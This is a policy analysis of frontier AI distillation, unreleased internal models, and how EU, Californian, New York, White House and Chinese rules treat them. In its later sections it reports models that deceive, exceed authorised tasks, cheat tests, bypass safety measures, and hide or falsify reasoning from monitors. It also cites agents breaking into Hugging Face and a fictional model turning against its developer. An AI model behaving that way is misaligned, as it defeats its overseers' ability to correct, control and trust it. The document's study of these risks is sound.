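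Anthropic's numbers fit both views. Lambert estimates that a typical training set for the early stage has around a million prompts. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would fill only a small part of it, while MiniMax's 13 million could fill it many times over. But a single agentic task can take dozens of exchanges. If each task took 50, a hypothetical figure, MiniMax would have collected 260,000 tasks.

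Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reported on 24 July that the Trump administration was accusing Moonshot of copying Fable. Lambert's conclusion that training on Fable's outputs probably had no effect on Kimi K3 is more convincing, because Anthropic had by then offered Fable to the public for less than four weeks in total, owing to the June shutdown. Training on the outputs of earlier Claude models may have had an effect, since Anthropic's February accusation against Moonshot predates Fable.

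Outsiders may also gain little for a technical reason: an API normally gives them text without probabilities. When Chi and colleagues trained a Qwen model on GPT-5-Chat's text, the training closed only about a third of a small gap in chat quality. Lambert adds that answers without the reasoning behind them are very hard to train on. However, OpenAI's student did reasonably well with only summaries, and enough text can carry a great deal of information.

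*Defenses Against Stealing Reasoning Must Consider the Reasoning Boundary* notes that researchers have reached conflicting results on whether distillation or reinforcement learning does more for reasoning. To settle the question for a commercial model, its developer would have to train it again without the copied data. Until someone does, the evidence supports the claim that copying lets a developer start cheaply, but not that it explains most of China's progress.

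### What outsiders can get from a held-back model

Outsiders can copy only from a model they can query. During MiniMax's campaign, Anthropic released a new Claude model and saw MiniMax redirect nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. If a model stays entirely inside the company, outsiders can learn from it only through whatever the company derives from it and releases, unless they break in.

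How much outsiders can learn from a public model depends on how the company made it. Anyone can download Llama 4 Maverick and read all its output probabilities, but they can copy only as much of Behemoth's ability as Maverick picked up. If a public student recovers 80% of its teacher's lead in some skill, and an outsider's copy recovers 80% of the student's lead, the copy ends up with 64% of the original lead. The loss could be much greater for some skills, since NVIDIA's student recovered only 17% of its teacher's lead on expert exam questions.

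If a company releases a model that truly lacks a skill, others can't copy that skill from it. Fable gives far less protection of this kind, because its answers come from Mythos unless a classifier is triggered, such as the one that looks for distillation attempts.

Outsiders can still gain access to a model restricted to chosen partners. Interconnects AI points out that this happened with Mythos, even during its most limited trial. It regards such access as a faster way for dangerous skills to spread than distillation, because intruders can use the model immediately, without first training a student model.

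### Selling the right to distil

Some investors and commentators want American companies to have a legal way to distil leading developers' models, which Chinese companies are accused of doing without permission. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* warns that otherwise Western businesses will depend on Chinese open-weight models whenever they want a model they can own and run themselves. It proposes that leading developers sell "structured training rights" to approved companies in Western and allied countries. Sequoia invests in AI companies, so it has a stake in the outcome.

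Slashdot's *Should US Open-Weight AI Labs 'Distill' Frontier Models Too?* (2026) reported that Garry Tan, who runs the start-up investor Y Combinator, also called for an "American distillation regime". Willison (2026) quotes the analyst Ben Thompson, who goes further and proposes a law that would let developers collect data for training and would void terms of service that forbid distillation, at least for American companies.

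Part of the dispute is about fairness, because AI companies trained on other people's writing, often without a licence, and now object when others train on their models' output. *The AI Model Distillation Paradox* (Klaassen, 2026) argues that Washington cannot defend the companies' training while calling distillation of their models an attack. The White House tries to distinguish the two practices by supporting distillation in general and condemning only large, covert campaigns.

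Google's deal with Apple suggests that a developer will sell distillation rights to a suitable customer. Apple puts its models into its own products, whereas a start-up that wants to publish weights is a much riskier customer. Anyone, including the Chinese companies that the scheme is meant to exclude, could download the start-up's model and distil from it with full access to its probabilities. A licence could forbid publication, but then the start-up could not release the open American models that Sequoia wants. A licence could also require safeguards, but users with the weights can remove those by fine-tuning.

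Thompson's law has another drawback. If developers could no longer forbid distillation, the surest remaining way to protect a strong model would be to keep it internal for longer and release a weaker one.

If, as Lambert suspects, the strongest model is often not the best teacher, the right to distil it may be worth less than its owner would charge. Lambert also suggests that open models may be easier to distil from because developers can modify them. Start-ups can already distil from open Chinese models for free, and Sequoia hopes to end their dependence on those models.

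## How the law treats a derived model and the unreleased model behind it

Laws on advanced AI models mostly take effect when a company puts a model on the market, or when training uses more than a set amount of computation. These tests work well enough when a company trains one model and sells it, but badly when it trains a large model, keeps it and sells a smaller one made from it. In that second case, European Union and California law produce nearly opposite results.

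### When the EU treats a derived model as a new one

The EU's AI Act puts duties on the *provider* of a general-purpose AI model, normally the company that develops it and places it on the EU market under its own name. Providers have had these duties since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine them since 2 August 2026. Its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how it interprets the Act. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but the Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines.

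As a rule of thumb, a model that generates language counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 arithmetic operations. Above 10^25, the Act presumes that the model poses a *systemic risk*. Its provider must then also test it for serious dangers, reduce them, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft.

In the Commission's view, a model begins with its large pretraining run, and the company's own later work on it does not create a new model. On this reading, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber is a version of GPT-5.6 Sol, and Claude Fable and Claude Mythos are one model in law as well as in fact. Kimi K3.1 Pro and the more dangerous version that Moonshot withheld are both versions of Kimi K3.

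Someone other than the original provider who modifies the model becomes the provider of a new model only if the change is significant. The Commission's working test is whether the modification used more than a third of the compute used to train the original. For a model trained with 3×10^25 operations, that means more than 10^25. If the modifier cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the test uses a third of the legal threshold instead, which is about 3.3×10^24 operations for a systemic-risk model and 3.3×10^22 for any other. The new provider has to document only the modification, unless the original was a systemic-risk model, in which case it takes on all the systemic-risk duties.

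The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances". This spares thousands of small businesses a lot of paperwork, but compute is a poor measure of how much a modification changes a model's danger. Fine-tuning an open-weight model to remove its refusals may take a tiny fraction of the original compute, far below the threshold for becoming a provider.

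Distillation doesn't clearly fall under either rule. The guidelines list it among the techniques that make it hard to tell where one model ends and another begins, but give no specific test for it. A student that starts from random weights could count as a new model because it has a large pretraining run of its own, or as the same model as its teacher because its developer built on the teacher to make it. The first reading seems better, because the second would make the Gemma 3 model with 1 billion weights legally the same model as a teacher that Google has never named.

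A company that distils another company's model, as Apple did with Gemini's outputs, trains its own weights, so it is most naturally the provider of a new model. A customer who fine-tunes a model through an API may not be the provider of the result, because the Commission treats control of the weights as an important factor in deciding who made the modification. Under OpenAI's distillation service, OpenAI keeps that control.

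### Whose compute counts

To find out whether a model passes the threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations, its provider adds up the compute that contributed to the model's abilities. The amount of the teacher model's compute that counts depends on how the provider made the student model.

| How the company makes the model | What counts towards 10^25 |
|---|---|
| Fine-tunes its own model | The original training and the fine-tuning |
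| Starts a student from existing weights, or merges the weights of several models | The training behind those weights, and the new training |
| Starts a student from random weights and trains it on a teacher's outputs | The student's training, and the running of the teacher to write training data that is not public |

In the last case, the company leaves out the compute it spent on training the teacher. The guidelines give no reason, but a plausible one is that counting it would make every small student of a very large teacher a systemic-risk model. The drawback is that a good teacher lets a developer get strong results from a student trained with little compute, so two students with the same counted compute can differ greatly in ability.

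The Commission may designate an individual model as posing a systemic risk if its abilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models, whatever its compute. It does not let providers avoid this classification by citing safeguards, so Fable's classifiers do not help Anthropic. Removing capabilities could help in principle, since a provider may argue that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones. But a provider would have trouble arguing this for a model like Claude Opus 5, which is weaker than Mythos 5 at writing exploits but about equal to it in general.

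### A teacher that never goes on sale

The Act applies to companies that place general-purpose models on the EU market. The Commission interprets this broadly, to include offering a model through an API, a download or a chatbot. It also includes using a model only internally, if that use is essential for providing a product or service to others or affects the rights of people in the EU. A company therefore cannot avoid the Act by offering its best model only inside a finished product such as Anthropic's Claude Security.

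It is much less clear whether the Act applies to a teacher model used only to train a student model. The student might not exist without the teacher, so the teacher seems essential to a product. Recital 97, an explanatory passage that guides interpretation of the Act, adds that the relevant duties should always apply to systemic-risk models because of the harm they could do.

The argument against treating the teacher as on the market is that the student runs without it once training is over, and that the Act's definition excludes models used for research and development before they reach the market. The Commission's form for describing training data also has a row for the provider's models that generated training data but are not on the market. That row would have little use if teaching a commercial student put the teacher on the market. This is only an inference from a form, but it is the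 best evidence of what the Commission assumes.

Apollo Research, an organisation that studies dangerous behaviour in AI models, argues that the Act's exemption for research and testing ends when a company deploys a model, whether internally or externally, though it accepts some uncertainty for general-purpose models. If Apollo Research is right, the Act does not cover pretraining a teacher model but may apply once staff use that model in their daily work.

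EU law covers a withheld version of a released model more easily than a separate withheld model. Once a company sells one version of a model in the EU, the law treats its other versions as the same model, and the company has to consider their risks too. Mythos would be covered through Fable even if no European organisation had access to Mythos. A separate teacher model, trained in its own run, might not be covered, although it could be just as dangerous.

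### Models "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed

Companies can show that they comply with the Act by following the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. Its safety and security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) applies only to systemic-risk models. It lets a company do less work on a model that is no more dangerous than one it has already assessed.

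To qualify as a *safe reference model*, the earlier model must have been on the market before the Code came out in July 2025, or the company must have put it through the full risk assessment, found the risks acceptable and sent a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The company must also know the model well, and is presumed to if it built the model itself.

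The new model then has to pass three tests:

1. The company foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm in question.
2. On light, up-to-date benchmarks relevant to that harm, the new model scores no higher than the reference model, apart from negligible differences.
3. The company knows of no difference in design, abilities, tendencies or safeguards that would materially increase the risk.

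The comparison applies to one kind of risk at a time, so a student model might qualify for the risk of biological weapons but not for the risk of hacking. If it qualifies for a risk, the company does not need independent outside testers for that risk before or after release. If it qualifies for every risk the company has identified, the company can also skip the report's six-monthly updates. The company still has to send the AI Office a report explaining why the model qualifies. If the reference model loses its status, the company has six months to find another or meet the full requirements.

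Google used similar reasoning when it shortened its danger tests of Gemma 3, but it did not publicly name the stronger model it relied on. Under the Code, it would at least have to name that model to the AI Office.

The conditions do not require a reference model assessed since July 2025 to be on sale. A company could apparently fully assess its unreleased teacher model, report it, and then release a series of student models with lighter testing. This gives companies a reason to report a teacher model that the Act may not otherwise cover, which is probably good.

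The third test is the weak point because it depends on differences that the company *knows* about. A student model can score below its teacher on every benchmark and still refuse fewer requests, or pick up a trait that nobody looked for. Reduced refusals are easier to catch in a specialist model. OpenAI trained the first GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse less than GPT-5.5, so it could pass the benchmark test for hacking but should still fail on safeguards. A trait acquired by subliminal learning would be harder to catch with light benchmarks, and the Code drops the requirement for outside testers for models that pass these tests.

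Samwald and colleagues also wrote internal use into the Code. A signatory should go ahead with developing, selling or using a model, even internally, only if it finds the risks acceptable. Its report to the AI Office must cover how it has used the model, including to develop or evaluate other models. It must protect unreleased weights against theft, unless a more capable model is already free to download. But the full assessment and the report are due by the time the model reaches the market, so the Code sets no clear date for a model that never does.

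### What Anthropic disclosed about Opus 5

Every provider, including those with open-weight models, must publish a summary of its training data. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets the format, and two of its entries concern parent models.

Under "Model dependencies", the provider names any model that it modified or fine-tuned to make the new one, but only if that model was already on the EU market. Under "Synthetic data", it covers data that it made with other AI models, including by distillation. It must name the general-purpose models it used if they are on the market. For other models, including its own unreleased ones, it gives "information", but the form does not explicitly require a name. It also gives a general description of these models' training data where this is known and where copyright holders and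 others need it to exercise their rights.

Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists "Not applicable" under model dependencies. If accurate, this means only that Opus 5 is not a modified version of a model that was already on sale in the EU. Anthropic could have given the same answer if it had fine-tuned Opus 5 from an unreleased model. It could also have done so if it had distilled Opus 5 from one, because distillation belongs under synthetic data.

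In that second entry, Anthropic states that it used synthetic text and images, and that some of the data came from "Anthropic models not available on the market". The summary also lists training data from employees' use of "internal-only model versions". So unreleased models contributed to Opus 5, which was unclear from the system card's reference to "other models".

Anthropic does not disclose which models these were, how much data they generated, or what they were trained on. It lists only types, such as large language models and speech-to-text models, where the template requires the names of generating models on the market. If any of these models were general-purpose models on sale in the EU, the entry does not meet the template's requirements. Mythos 5 could still be among the unnamed sources, although it would be odd to describe it as unavailable when Fable 5, the same model, was on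 public sale.

The AI Office can request corrections, and a bad summary can lead to a fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The European Commission wants these entries to help companies find out whether others have used their models for distillation. A developer that secretly trained on Claude and sells in the EU would have to name Claude, in effect admitting a breach of Anthropic's terms, so it might leave the entry blank. A provider can lawfully avoid naming a model if it trains on a public dataset of that model's answers. It reports the data as a public dataset and, if the dataset is small, may only have to describe it in general terms.

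### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models based on their training rather than their sale. It defines a *frontier model* as a broadly capable model trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. Most of its duties fall on developers of such models whose corporate group had revenues above $500 million in the previous year.

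Several of those duties apply to a model that stays inside the company. The developer must publish a framework explaining how it manages catastrophic risks, including risks from internal use and from a model getting around the company's own controls. The framework must also explain how the company protects unreleased weights and how it reviews risks before deciding to use a model extensively in-house. The developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it has made of the risks from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses.

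The public gets less information than the state. A developer has to publish a report on a specific model only when it *deploys* the model, which means making it available to a third party for something other than developing or testing it. Giving Mythos Preview to selected partners would count as deployment, but Anthropic's staff using Model 2 would not. The summaries on internal use go to the state, not the public. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is small compared with the cost of training one of these models.

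SB 53 does not mention distillation. A fine-tuned specialist's compute total includes the compute used to train its parent, and the specialist counts as a new or substantially modified frontier model when the company deploys it. On the most natural reading, the "original training run" of a student model that starts from random weights is the student's own, so the parent's compute is not included. A company could therefore distil a very strong student with 5×10^25 operations, which is below the law's threshold, and have no obligations for it under this law.

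New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million. It also covered any model made from one of these by *knowledge distillation*, if the compute for the distilled model cost more than $5 million. The governor signed the bill that December on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. The amended Act, which applies from January 2027, largely adopts California's approach. California's definition has no distillation clause, so under that wording New York would lose the only American provision written for companies that sell a distilled model and withhold the original.

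Dropping the old clause simplifies compliance for companies that operate in both states. But the clause was better targeted than a compute threshold alone, because it covered a model distilled from a dangerous one only if the distilled model was expensive to produce.

### The White House accord

Apart from measures such as the June export control order on Fable and Mythos, the federal government has relied on voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and NVIDIA signed an accord on what the administration now calls "super intelligence". As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of control:

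- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment, with attention to hacking, biological and chemical risks
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure problems are fixed

The accord's first layer covers training as well as deployment, so it applies to an unsold teacher model from the start. The accord is clearer on this point than the EU's AI Act, but far weaker, because it creates no legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes it as formalised self-regulation with a vague reference to possible future laws, and reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start".

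Deadlines followed on 3 December. *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that the companies agreed to set up their internal teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. They are to create the independent committees and write standards for the internal controls by the end of January 2027. The "key areas" that the controls must monitor are still not fully defined. An auditor hired this month could therefore start work before the scope of the audit is decided, and the companies could reasonably differ over whether a distilled student needs its own audit.

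### China's draft export controls

On 16 October 2026, China's government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models and agents. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas, but not foreigners' access to them through websites, apps or APIs. Technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers would be exempt, and new open-source exports would get simpler licensing.

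A Chinese company could therefore keep its strongest model on servers in China and sell access worldwide. It might need a licence to install the same model in a data centre abroad, for example for a foreign bank that wants its data to stay in its own country. The obvious alternative is to offer such a customer a smaller derived model. That may not avoid the controls, because the reported terms do not settle whether the derived model itself falls under a listed technology, or whether it counts as an export of technology from the restricted model behind it.

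The exemption for public technology matters more to companies like Moonshot, which publish their weights. Once a student model is lawfully public, controls on deploying it abroad restrict little, but they still apply to an unpublished teacher model. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) adds that, until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance.

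### A worked example

Suppose a large American company trains a teacher model with 5×10^26 operations and never sells it. The company then uses the teacher's outputs to train a student model from random weights, with 10^25 operations, and sells the student in the EU and the United States. The company has signed both the Code and the accord. The last row, on China, is for a Chinese company with the same two models.

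| Rules | Teacher, 5×10^26, never sold | Student, 10^25, sold |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Unclear: 50 times the systemic-risk threshold, but perhaps never on the market | Documentation, copyright policy and training summary; systemic-risk duties if the count exceeds 10^25 |
| EU Code of Practice | Covered if the Act applies; may serve as the safe reference model | If it poses a systemic risk, lighter duties where it is similarly safe or safer |
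| California, SB 53 | Framework, summaries on internal use, incident reports; no public report on the model | Probably nothing |
| New York, RAISE Act | Much as in California, from January 2027 | Nothing under California's definition; covered by the 2025 text |
| White House accord | All four layers, voluntarily | Depends on what "frontier" means |
| China's draft | Nothing while it stays in China | A licence may be needed to deploy it abroad, but not to offer access through an API |

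The student's status in the EU comes down to a detail. The presumption of systemic risk applies *above* 10^25 operations, so its own training leaves it exactly on the line. Running the teacher to write private training data then adds to the total. Let $N_T$ and $N_S$ be the active weights of teacher and student, $s$ the share of the student's training tokens that the teacher wrote, and $k$ the number of tokens the teacher wrote for each one the company kept. At two operations per weight to run a model on a token and six to train it, the total is

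$$C = 10^{25}\left(1 + \frac{2N_T}{6N_S}\,s\,k\right)$$

If the teacher is ten times the student's size and generated 1% of the training tokens, and the company discarded none of its output, the total is about 1.03×10^25 floating-point operations. If the company kept only one in ten of the teacher's tokens, the total is 1.33×10^25, because the European Commission also counts the compute used to generate discarded data. The Commission accepts estimates within 30%, so a company near the threshold could report a total below it.

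The guidelines are less clear when the student is trained to match the teacher's probabilities. If the company ran the teacher over all of the student's training text, as Meta did with Behemoth for Maverick, those runs would bring the total to 4.3×10^25. The guidelines explicitly count compute used to generate synthetic data, but computing probabilities for existing text may not qualify. Their general rule, to count all compute that contributed to the model's abilities, favours including those runs.

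Under New York's 2025 text, the student model's training cost would have determined whether the law covered it. An NVIDIA H100 chip running at half its peak speed does about 1.8×10^18 operations an hour, so 10^25 operations take about 5.6 million chip-hours. At an assumed $2 an hour, that costs about $11 million, more than twice the $5 million limit.

If the company instead starts the student from a cut-down copy of the teacher's weights, the EU's count includes the teacher's training and rises to at least 5.1×10^26. California would probably count that training too, because the student would be a material modification of an earlier model, and the student would then be a frontier model there. A developer that wants fewer legal duties therefore has a reason to start from random weights, even where reusing the teacher's weights would be cheaper.

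## Should the strongest models stay inside the companies?

Companies are largely free to decide whether anyone outside gets to use their best models. By late 2026, two groups were challenging that freedom. Some employees of Anthropic and OpenAI thought the newest models were too dangerous to release at all. Critics outside the companies wanted to stop them from using unreleased models to build new ones.

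### How far the public lags

The best figures are in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier AI models, spent eleven weeks on Anthropic's internal records. It compared models on AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. According to 新智元's *Anthropic最强Model 4首次曝光！RSI狂飙2倍速* (2026), a Chinese press account of the findings, an unreleased model called Model 4 scored 178.6, the public Claude Opus 5.5 scored 174.5, and Mythos 5.1 scored 172.5.

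Brinton, in *If it's not safe for the public*, used METR's chart to calculate the daily gap between the best internal model and the best public one from late February, when staff got an early Mythos Preview, to late September, when they got Model 4. The internal model led by about 5 points on average, or 5.4 after accounting for the weeks when Fable was offline.

A point on this index means little by itself, but METR also estimated how fast Anthropic's scores rise, which makes a conversion possible:

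$$\text{lag in months} = 12 \times \frac{\text{gap in points}}{\text{points gained per year}}$$

Scores rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and by about 29 a year afterwards. Five points is about two months of progress at the newer rate and four months at the older one. The newer rate fits better because all of Brinton's period falls after the change, but that rate is uncertain. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR's estimate of the speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on assumptions about how hard the benchmark tasks are. The lag could therefore be anywhere from 1.4 to 3.6 months.

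The gap also varies widely around the average. It jumps when staff get a new model and shrinks when the company releases one. Staff had Mythos Preview for 15 weeks before the public got a model of that class, Fable 5. The scores are not exact either. When METR left out three benchmarks with faulty or unusually hard questions, Model 4's score rose by 1.1 points, more than a quarter of its lead over Opus 5.5.

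*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* points out that Anthropic calculates AECI partly from internal benchmarks, so the scores are not directly comparable with the public index it is based on. Model 4's 178.6 therefore should not be compared directly with a public score for an OpenAI model. AECI also measures general ability, but the public lags further on hacking and biology because Fable's classifiers send those questions to a weaker model.

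Anthropic had held back Mythos Preview because of what other people might do with it, but in the autumn OpenAI held back a model because of how the model itself behaved. On 28 September Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which was planned for October. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do. Two other models of the same generation, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra, did reach the public, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so the decision set the public back by some weeks.

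### The proposal to keep the best models inside

*AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, November 2026), which cites more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI, reports that many employees no longer believe the companies can safely release their newest internal models. Some want the companies to stop releasing frontier models and use them only internally, while others want them to stop training new ones.

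People who want the strongest models kept inside the companies still want everyone else to benefit from them. Companies could offer products for business, science, mathematics and other fields without giving customers direct access to the strongest model behind them. This already happens to some extent in mathematics. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and others can use the proof without having access to the model.

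Proofs suit this arrangement especially well because other mathematicians can check them and they can't hurt anyone. Protein designs are harder to check and may be dangerous. The product also has to be narrow. If customers can use it to get a full answer to any scientific question, the company has in effect released the model and still needs the same classifiers. Claude Security is narrow enough to avoid this, but that makes it less flexible.

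*AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published in April 2025, gives an early description of such an arrangement. A fictional company, OpenBrain, uses a model called Agent-3 for its own research and sells the public Agent-3-mini, which is weaker and costs a tenth as much. In outside tests before the release, a fine-tuned copy of Agent-3-mini gives amateurs alarmingly good help with biological weapons. OpenBrain still releases Agent-3-mini because it resists jailbreaks and its weights stay on the company's servers. Two months later OpenBrain has Agent-4, which it does not release and which turns against the company. The public model is useful and fairly safe, but outsiders can learn very little from it about what is happening inside OpenBrain.

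### Does keeping a model inside make it safe?

Mills's sources were alarmed for several reasons. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for passing tests, and more capable models get better at cheating on them, including by bypassing safety measures. Researchers used to catch bad behaviour by reading a model's reasoning, but the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version for the monitors. Unreleased models also caused some of the industry's worst incidents, including the break-in at Hugging Face.

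These concerns are reasonable, but they are a weak argument for continuing to use the models internally. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were running in their developer's internal test environment. Anthropic made the same point in reply: "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Its spokesperson said the company's responsibility begins in training and covers its own use of models, and that it had delayed pretraining a recent model to improve security. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases.

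Internal use can be less protected than public use. Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*, quotes Alan Chan and Sam Manning, who have written about AI risk with senior researchers at both companies, as saying that many times "internal safeguards have not been deployed". Companies build classifiers mainly to stop customers from doing harm, so it is unsurprising that they sometimes leave them off for their own staff. But a classifier can also catch an agent that attacks something without being asked to.

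Misuse is a much better reason for keeping a model inside the company. If people outside cannot send it requests, they cannot jailbreak it or collect its answers for distillation. A thief or a dishonest employee could still misuse it, but far fewer people would have the chance.

This protection is temporary because other developers catch up. The open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5 on AISI's simulated networks within months. If two American companies stopped releasing their best models, they would give defenders some extra months. Giving them longer would require nearly every other leading developer to do the same, including those in China that publish their weights.

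### Power, scrutiny and money

People who keep the strongest models to themselves also gain power over everyone else. Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026) argues that fear of superintelligence leads to decisions that make AI "less transparent and more consolidated". This criticism has some force even for people who share the fear. A company with the only model that can design a certain class of drugs or find flaws in everyone's software would decide who benefits and in what order. Anthropic already did this on a small scale with Project Glasswing.

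Companies also gain commercially from keeping their strongest models internal. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding product Codex, wrote that Astra "was probably our biggest competitive advantage while it wasn't generally available" and that it let the team bring some plans forward by six months (Liberty, 2026, *Living One Model Ahead*). By mid-August OpenAI's researchers were using 3.1 days of agents' work for every day of human work.

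OpenAI later released the model Sottiaux was talking about, because selling access pays for the next one. So far, the need for revenue has usually led companies to release their strongest models. They could reduce that need by continuing to make the models they sell better and cheaper, partly through distillation, while keeping the largest new model internal. Customers would still see progress every few months and might not notice that the companies had something better.

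Some people doubt that danger is the main reason for withholding models. *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, a post in Gary Marcus's newsletter, treats Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos as publicity. The company called the model too dangerous to release, then sold it with guardrails two months later. Several people now at Anthropic had also worked on GPT-2, which OpenAI initially withheld as too dangerous in 2019. Publicity may well have been a welcome side effect, but it can't be the whole explanation, because AISI and others confirmed that the Mythos models were unusually good at hacking, and Glasswing partners reported thousands of serious flaws.

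Outsiders cannot settle such arguments while the companies control the evidence. METR had more access than it expected, and concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before October 2025. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the increase. Readers cannot check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative before the report was published, to avoid helping other developers speed up.

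The August risk report shows how a redaction can withhold information that matters to regulators. According to Brinsa, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the central estimate was only just below two, and the company considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. Both statements were honest, but a regulator deciding how urgently to act would have wanted the private one.

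Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, explains why a trusted auditor cannot fully solve this. An auditor can verify that a company has met a standard, but there is no standard for whether a model might try to escape human control, because researchers have not settled on how to measure it. They can only develop one by debating evidence that they can all see. If companies keep their strongest models internal, outside researchers will usually not see the evidence about them.

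### Patel's proposal

On 2 December 2026 Patel proposed a rule that would push companies the other way. No company could use a model to help build its successor until the public had been using it for at least 90 days. The argument has five steps:

1. The most dangerous thing a company can do with a model is to have it build better models, which is known as *recursive self-improvement*. Any hidden fault can pass to the next model, and the next model can do more damage.
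2. The problems a company has to solve before releasing a model are a subset of the ones it has to solve before trusting the model with that work. If its monitors can't catch a model helping somebody with a biological weapon, they won't catch a group of agents secretly poisoning the training data of future models.
3. A model that is too dangerous for the public is therefore too dangerous for AI research.
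4. Without a rule, the gap between internal and public models will widen. Preparing a release slows down research, and each new model may anger people who lose their jobs to it. Getting to superintelligence first, meanwhile, is worth far more to a company than a few extra months of sales.
5. The law should therefore make public use a condition of using a model for AI research.

Patel does not want companies to release everything at once. They could take as long as they needed to make a model honest and build classifiers, and the public version could refuse to help with frontier AI research so that foreign rivals could not use it to catch up. A version like Fable would count as the public version, and Anthropic could use Mythos to build its successor only after Fable had been on sale for 90 days.

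Patel expects that millions of users would find faults that a company's own staff had missed, and that the public and governments would learn what AI could do before it started building something stronger. The leading company would also find it harder to pull far ahead in secret. Brinton, who would let companies use only released models for research, adds that hidden models intensify the race between developers. That is plausible, because a company that can't see what its rival has may assume the worst.

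The fourth step is a forecast, and the record so far supports only part of it. Anthropic's unreleased models have led its public ones by about two months on average, which is not a large lead. But as progress speeds up, the same delay leaves a larger gap in capability. Two months of progress added 2.5 index points at the old rate and adds nearly 5 now.

### Is a model too risky for the public also too risky for AI research?

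Patel's second step is the weak one, because public use and internal research expose a model to different dangers.

| Danger | In public use | In AI research inside the company |
|---|---|---|
| Strangers seek help with weapons or hacking | Serious | Small, because the users are vetted staff |
| The model deceives people or exceeds its instructions | Serious, but often limited to one customer's task | Worse, because the harm can spread to later models |
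| The model quietly sabotages AI research | Small, if it refuses such work | The most serious of all |
| Somebody steals the weights | Serious | Equally serious |

The two sets of dangers in the table overlap, but each includes some that the other doesn't. For example, Anthropic thought Mythos Preview too dangerous for the public because criminals might use it to break into other people's systems. Even a perfectly obedient model can be dangerous in this way. The model needed protection against hostile users, but there were hardly any such users inside the company. An Anthropic engineer who asks it to speed up a training program is not going to use it to break into someone's systems.

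GPT-6.1 Astra fits Patel's argument much better. If a model deceives people and strays beyond its authorised tasks, those faults matter more when it helps train its successor than when it writes office reports. A company that considers such a model unfit for customers should have to explain why it is fit for AI research.

A model that is safe for the public may still be unsafe for AI research. Customers would find many kinds of bad behaviour in 90 days. But Patel would let the public version refuse frontier AI work, so customers would learn least about how the model behaves in the work the rule is meant to control. A company would still need internal tests for sabotage.

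The rule could also make releases less careful. A company that delays a release now loses sales but can continue its research. Under Patel's rule, the delay would hold up research too, putting more pressure on the people who approve safeguards to call them finished. Even without such a rule, Anthropic released Fable 5 a week after calling all existing safeguards too weak. A regulator would also have to prevent companies from releasing models in name only, for example at a price nobody would pay or behind classifiers that block almost everything.

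None of this defeats the proposal, but scrutiny and the distribution of power are better reasons for it than the slogan about danger. Public release lets outsiders test a model for themselves, which even a well-run private audit doesn't.

### Waiting without releasing

Patel was amending an idea from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues for slowing AI development without stopping it, because a pause would be infeasible and authoritarian states must not develop powerful AI first. The law he outlines would make a company wait after training a significantly more capable model before using it to improve future models. The wait would initially be 60 to 90 days, and an agency could extend it substantially. The company would not have to release the model to anyone.

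Under the same outline, companies would have to assess the risks whenever they started to train a frontier model or use it internally, and outside evaluators would work inside the companies with roughly the access of an employee. The government could block internal use as well as releases. These measures address the fault in the internal-only proposal more directly than Patel's rule does, because they apply to a dangerous model whether or not anyone sells it.

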